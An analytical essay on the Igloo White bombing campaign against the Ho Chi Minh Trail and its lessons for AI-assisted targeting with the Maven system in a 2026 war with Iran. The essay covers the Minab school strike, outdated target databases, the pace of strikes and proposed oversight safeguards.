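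Deceiving the aircrews was easier, and the evidence for it is better. The North Vietnamese built dummy truck parks with wooden or canvas vehicles, visible from the air but not suspiciously obvious. They left burnt-out trucks by the roadside to draw attention away from repairable ones. Sometimes they put cans of fuel inside a wreck. When gunfire set the fuel alight, the blaze blinded the aircraft's infrared sensors and looked like a truck burning. This could satisfy even the later, stricter rule that a truck had to burn or explode.

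Concealment probably protected the Trail more than any of this. Work crews hung vines and fresh branches on trellises over the roads, and by January 1973 a truck could drive the length of the Trail under cover except at stream crossings. Aerial photographs missed many of these roads, so planners didn't know to put sensors beside them. When bombs cut a road, traffic controllers linked by telephone sent the trucks another way while crews repaired it. During the 1971–72 campaign, convoys also used the gap between the day aircraft leaving in the late afternoon and the gunships arriving.

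Some parts of the system failed without enemy interference. Heat and humidity ruined the tiny "gravel" mines meant to reveal people on foot. Slay thought the mines worthless even after improvements, and nearly everyone in the Air Force agreed. Without them, a standard seismic sensor could detect walking men only within about 50 metres, or perhaps 30 in rain forest. Soldiers mostly used footpaths away from the truck roads, and the Air Force did not know where the paths were. Pentagon analysts later doubted that air attacks had killed or wounded even 1 percent of these soldiers.

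### What reached the South

To calculate the supplies delivered, Seventh Air Force analysts estimated the cargo entering the Trail and subtracted what they thought the bombing had destroyed. In the first campaign they counted 2.09 tons of supplies lost for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each one damaged, which came to about 10,000 tons for the season's 4,356 destroyed and 1,653 damaged trucks. They added more for every fire or secondary explosion at a supply dump. Any exaggeration in the truck claims therefore raised the estimate of supplies destroyed and lowered the estimate of supplies delivered.

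They concluded by this method that only 18 percent of the cargo entering southern Laos in the first campaign reached the battlefields. The other 82 percent included cargo destroyed by bombing, but also food and fuel that the Trail's own drivers, gunners and labourers used, and cargo that they stored for later.

For 1970–71 the Air Force reported that 11.7 percent of 60,158 tons was delivered, which is about 7,000 tons, or 35 tons a day. General Momyer, who admired the campaign, later put the share delivered at about a quarter, more than twice as much. How much the North Vietnamese needed is also uncertain. In 1969 Seventh Air Force estimated that normal fighting in the South took 43 tons a day, while sceptics in Washington thought 10 to 15 truckloads would be enough, or about 21 to 31 tons at 2.09 tons a truck. By the sceptics' estimate, even the Air Force's lowest figure for deliveries,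 35 tons a day, was enough.

In 1971, the planners of the last campaign reviewed the supply figures for the previous four and found that they were inconsistent. Sensor data suggested that 135,360 tons had entered the Trail, but the Air Force had recorded 99,494 tons destroyed, 53,304 tons consumed along the way and 15,290 tons delivered. These add up to about 168,000 tons, some 33,000 more than the sensor estimate of what had entered.

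The planners dealt with this by reducing the figure for destroyed supplies by more than a third, to less than half of what had entered. They also warned that the tonnages were only an index of the bombing's effects. They deserve credit for examining the problem, but they chose the new figure largely because it made the totals balance. And they kept the estimate of supplies leaving at the far end, which relied on sensors along the known roads and so missed cargo that left by unknown ones. This is the strongest support in the record for Edwards's complaint that the system supplied the statistics by which its operators judged it.

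People with less at stake in the figures gave much lower estimates of the damage. Thomas Thayer, who had run an office that analysed the war for the Pentagon, suggested that more than two-thirds of the cargo starting down the Trail reached the battlefield. He thought the bombing probably limited the fighting in the South, but that the limit was "pretty high" because the forces there needed so few supplies. Even Major General George Keegan, who had been Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, said afterwards that air power could impede only "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. Both estimates imply that most of the cargo got through, though they do not measure quite the same thing.

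The CIA thought the only sound test of the campaign was what the North Vietnamese could do in the South. Some of their forces there went hungry, and one officer who served south of Da Nang in 1969 remembered having nothing to eat. The bombing may not have been the cause, because the communist side had used up men and supplies in the 1968 Tet offensive and ground troops had captured some of its stores. Momyer cited the lack of a big attack in spring 1971 as proof that the campaign had worked, but a Pentagon review could not tell whether Hanoi was short of supplies or just waiting for the Americans to leave.

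### The offensive of 1972

Before the last campaign, the planners had concluded that North Vietnam's stockpiles along the Trail could support about a month of sustained combat. They assumed North Vietnamese forces could not greatly increase the fighting while American troops withdrew. On 30 March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Part of the force crossed the demilitarized zone, and part attacked from bases along the Trail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, tanks had come all the way down the Trail undetected.

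General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how his staff had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, replied in May that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error". He blamed the coverage rather than the sensors themselves, which had monitored only the known roads that trucks could use. Much of the equipment had probably come at least part of the way by other routes. He believed that many more sensors, better maps and a larger staff to read the signals could have detected the build-up, but that the expense and loss of life in Laos would have been prohibitive.

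Some Air Force analysts still thought that the bombing had worked. Colonel Herman Gilster suggested in a later study that Hanoi might have attacked because its stocks in the South were dwindling and would soon be too low to fight with. That is possible, since North Vietnam could choose when to fight and needed few supplies when it was not fighting. But Momyer had taken the quiet of 1971 as a sign of success. If an invasion is also a sign of success, it is hard to think of anything the enemy could have done that would have counted as a sign of failure. The offensive shows that the estimates were badly wrong on the question that mattered most to the Americans, whether the enemy could mount a major attack, though it does not prove that the bombing had no effect.

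### The cost and Nalty's verdict

North Vietnamese gunners and missile crews shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry-season campaigns, according to Nalty. The Air Force lost 56 in the first campaign, and 60, 11 and 23 aircraft were lost in the next three. The total was less than a third of the 541 lost in Rolling Thunder. Nalty also puts the running cost of the surveillance network at about $200 million a year, a fifth of the figure later writers often give.

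The number of people killed on the ground is much harder to establish. Seventh Air Force claimed that the first campaign had killed 20,723 people. Its analysts assumed that air attack killed 5 percent of the soldiers marching south, then worked out further deaths from the number and type of bombs dropped on trucks, guns and depots. Nalty calls the result "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the Air Force later abandoned the practice.

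That tally covered soldiers and Trail labourers, but not villagers. Many of the labourers were Laotians whom the North Vietnamese had forced to work. The American embassy in Laos checked proposed targets against its records of friendly villages, but it also opened some stretches of road to attack as free-fire zones. Nalty writes that Laotians loyal to the government had "presumably fled" the region, which is little assurance about an area that the United States bombed for years.

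In his final chapter Nalty concludes that the bombing made the war more expensive for North Vietnam without weakening its resolve, and that the bombing and the ground raids into Laos and Cambodia together changed only when the North attacked. He argues that bombing supply lines could not succeed unless heavy ground fighting forced the enemy to use up supplies faster than he could replace them. Until 1972 the North Vietnamese could usually avoid that by choosing when to fight. Nalty, who was writing the Air Force's official history, gives its aircrews full credit for how they flew. But he writes that, without an accurate map of the Trail, they had been trying "to do the impossible" for nearly five years, at a cost of billions.

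## Does the warning apply to AI-enabled targeting?

The nearest current equivalent of Igloo White is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. American forces relied on it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven handles far more kinds of information than Igloo White's computers in Thailand did, so lessons from Laos may not apply to it.

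### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone footage than they could watch. Google withdrew from the contract in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, as Klare explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

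*Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay by Kevin T. Baker in Artificial Bureaucracy, is the fullest public description of the targeting steps. It draws on product demonstrations and training material. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. An operator can turn one into a formal target with three clicks, and the software then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit it. An officer picks from the list. Depending on the unit, that choice goes to another officer for approval or straight to the people who carry it out.

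In late 2024 Maven also gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Baker says language models in Maven only summarise documents and answer questions, and do not detect targets or choose weapons. Klare says commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by importance. Both can be right, but ranking targets also matters because it affects which are bombed first. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has brought in OpenAI and other companies.

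Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days. If all three figures are right, the pace fell to about 330 targets a day after the first day and stayed close to that. Planners had probably prepared much of the opening target list before the war. None of the figures shows how many targets the same forces would have hit without AI.

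### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early reports put the death toll at 170 or more. The mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

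The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, as Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). President Trump said a month later that he did not think it was an American strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

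The underlying mistake was fairly clearly an outdated database entry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Baker writes that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Satellite images showed dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the change but that it never reached the database.

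AI's part in the error is less certain. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In September, Bloomberg's sources inside the Pentagon review said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

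These accounts are compatible, because software that reads a wrong record will pass on a wrong target, which a person can then approve. None of the accounts suggests that image-recognition software mistook a school for a base. AI probably helped turn an old human error into a strike, but nobody outside the inquiry can say whether the strike would have happened without AI.

### Writers who make the comparison

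Writers linked Igloo White to later wars well before Maven. Antoine Bousquet discussed it in *The Scientific Way of Warfare* (2009) as an example of warfare modelled on computing and control systems. Derek Gregory's essay "Lines of Descent" (2011) and Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* (2015) connected it to armed drones.

Baker directly compares Igloo White with Maven. He argues that the military has always tried to shorten the time between seeing something and destroying it, and that "every attempt has produced the same failure". In his view, Maven removed the delays and disagreements in which people used to catch mistakes.

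His account of Igloo White is too simple, however. He says nobody in the process could look at what the sensors had detected, but spotter pilots did so in early 1968. He treats the trick of playing recorded truck noises as established, though the evidence for it is thin. He also says nobody outside the system had standing to challenge its numbers, yet the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency routinely discounted them. These mistakes make Igloo White look more like a closed system than it was, as Edwards's mistakes did. They don't settle whether Maven shares Igloo White's real weaknesses.

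### Acting on a proxy

In Laos the Air Force detected vibrations and bombed on the assumption that they came from enemy trucks. Maven's images are much better evidence, because they can show whether a vehicle is a truck or an ox cart, and a drone can film the same road for hours. Guided missiles can also hit a single building, while Commando Bolt's cluster bombs covered an area about 900 metres long.

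A picture of a vehicle does not show who is inside. In 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but the commander was wrong about who was in it. Igloo White's seismic sensors had a similar limitation, because they could detect a truck but not whether it belonged to the enemy.

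At Minab the proxy was a label in a database. Combining sources is supposed to catch a bad label, but this works only if the sources are independent. Suppose two sources each misidentify one target in 20. If their errors are unrelated, they will both misidentify only one target in 400. If the second source copied the first, they will both misidentify one in 20, and the target file will appear to have two independent sources when it has one.

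In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a targeting error made without AI. CIA analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav supply agency and worked out its position from three outdated maps. They chose a spot 440 metres from the agency, where the embassy had recently moved. Lindsay, whose book Baker draws on, calls the problem "circular reporting", because each review relied on the one before. AI has greatly improved object detection, but it does much less to establish whose the objects are if it relies on the same records.

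### Faking the proxy

Maven should be harder to fool than Igloo White's microphones. A recording of engine noise won't fool a camera, and a canvas truck that looks real from above gives off no engine heat or radio signals, so an enemy has to fool several instruments at once. The North Vietnamese managed something like this by putting cans of fuel inside wrecks, so deception is still possible.

Trained image classifiers also have a weakness that seismic sensors did not. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can change its output substantially (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). An enemy who learned which changes mattered could paint or arrange equipment to mislead the classifier, but learning this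 would probably require access to the software, or to something similar to practice on.

Chapa was describing how such systems can fail, not a trick that Iran had used. The accounts of Minab involve neglect but no deception, so they do not support this premise. Deception is a plausible danger, but the present evidence for it is weaker than for the other parts of the comparison.

### Scoring one's own strikes

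The White House said the military had struck 13,000 targets and maintained that all of them were legitimate. The New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings. Like Seventh Air Force's truck counts, the White House's total measures the military's effort better than the enemy's losses.

According to Klare, Maven can also take in damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Igloo White had no link this fast between its scores and its next targets. An error in a damage report could remove a surviving missile launcher from the list, or send aircraft back to bomb a decoy they had already destroyed.

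Outsiders can check far more now than they could in Laos. Satellite images and phone videos reach the public within days, and UN investigators counted the dead at Minab. A photograph of a collapsed building is much better evidence than a fire that an aircrew saw at night, but it proves only that the missile hit the building. The target file for Minab was wrong, so an assessor who compared the ruins with it would have recorded a success.

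The Pentagon still decides when to release its own findings. An official told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school (95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). CNN later reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the main report until after the November midterm elections.

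Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The early history of Maven supports him. The military introduced it in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi found that civilian harm there increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so this does not prove that Maven caused the increase, and Maven's defenders cannot easily show that it made bombing safer.

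### A target every 86 seconds

One thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. If 5 percent were wrong, a rate assumed only for illustration, that would be 50 wrong targets a day. At the same error rate, 13,000 targets would include 650 wrong ones.

A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention than that, because staff review targets in parallel and prepare many fixed targets months or years beforehand. Twenty people working at once could each spend nearly 29 minutes on a target and still get through 1,000 in a day.

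In Army exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled a volume of work that took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Artificial Bureaucracy. If each group worked around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people would have 48 hours of combined working time per target, and 20 people would have 29 minutes. Much of the time saved may previously have been spent copying data between eight or nine separate systems, and losing that work does no harm. Some of it may have been spent questioning whether targets were valid, but the headcounts don't show how much. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, which would leave each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

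Haste only partly explains Minab, because there had been more than a decade to correct the outdated record. Speed may still have removed the last chance to notice the error. Bloomberg reported that Maven reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. It also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and connected this to staff cuts.

Supporters of these systems usually reply that a person still decides. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes "AI supporting the kill chain" from "AI controlling the kill chain". He told Task & Purpose that the standard should be whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. That standard is a sensible way to decide who is responsible. Judging by published accounts, Maven's use in Iran counts as support under his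 standard.

But Igloo White was also a support system, even in Commando Bolt, and its operators still had little idea what they had hit. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". An approver needs enough time and information to refuse, and superiors who will accept a refusal.

Some evidence suggests that such officers prevent mistakes. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied the air operations centre of the 2003 invasion, where British officers led some shifts and reconsidered the risks before approving strikes. Baker reports that those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under tighter rules, so their slower pace may not have been the cause.

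AI could also make each decision more accurate and still increase the total number of mistakes. If it halved the assumed error rate to 2.5 percent while tripling the targets to 3,000 a day, wrong targets would rise from 50 to 75 a day.

### Targets hit and wars won

By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was nearly exhausted. In late November, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Seventh Air Force's officers made a similar mistake with their truck counts.

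The results in Iran were in some ways easier to verify than the truck counts. The first day's strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and confirming his death didn't require a disputed formula. AI is also not mainly to blame for the failure to win. O'Connor points out that American leaders talked of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. The premise is true, but it applies to bombing in general. AI's particular contribution is to make new targets easy to produce, so commanders can keep striking for longer without asking what the campaign is for.

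### Safeguards and current policy

The Pentagon's main rule, a 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Lindsay classes Maven as a decision support system, not a weapon, so the directive has little bearing on how Maven proposes targets. The law of war still requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, whatever software they use. Pentagon strategy, meanwhile, favours speed. Its 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and the 2026 version calls for an "AI-first" force.

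After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Staff also have stricter procedures for updating information on planned targets before a strike. These changes address the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. It would help to give each record an expiry date, after which nobody could strike the site until someone had checked it against a fresh and separate source.

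The obvious safeguard against deception is to test the software against decoys built by people trying to beat it, without warning the operators. The 2023 directive already calls for weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. The Pentagon could apply the same standard to software that proposes targets.

People outside the command that ordered the strikes should assess the damage. They would not have to investigate every strike. If 50 of 1,000 targets were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 50. The sample must include strikes recorded as successes, and the assessors must check whether the target was the right one as well as whether the missile hit it.

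Commanders could guard against haste by recording how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target, since a reviewer who never rejects any probably isn't really reviewing them. Bringing back the civilian-harm specialists would give someone the job of objecting. If investigators could also audit decisions afterwards, as Chapa calls for, they could more easily see when an objection had been ignored.

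Changing the software cannot turn a long target list into a strategy. Commanders need a measure of success that does not depend on the number of strikes, like the one the CIA preferred in Vietnam. For Iran, they could track how many missiles it can still launch and how many ships can safely pass through the Strait of Hormuz.
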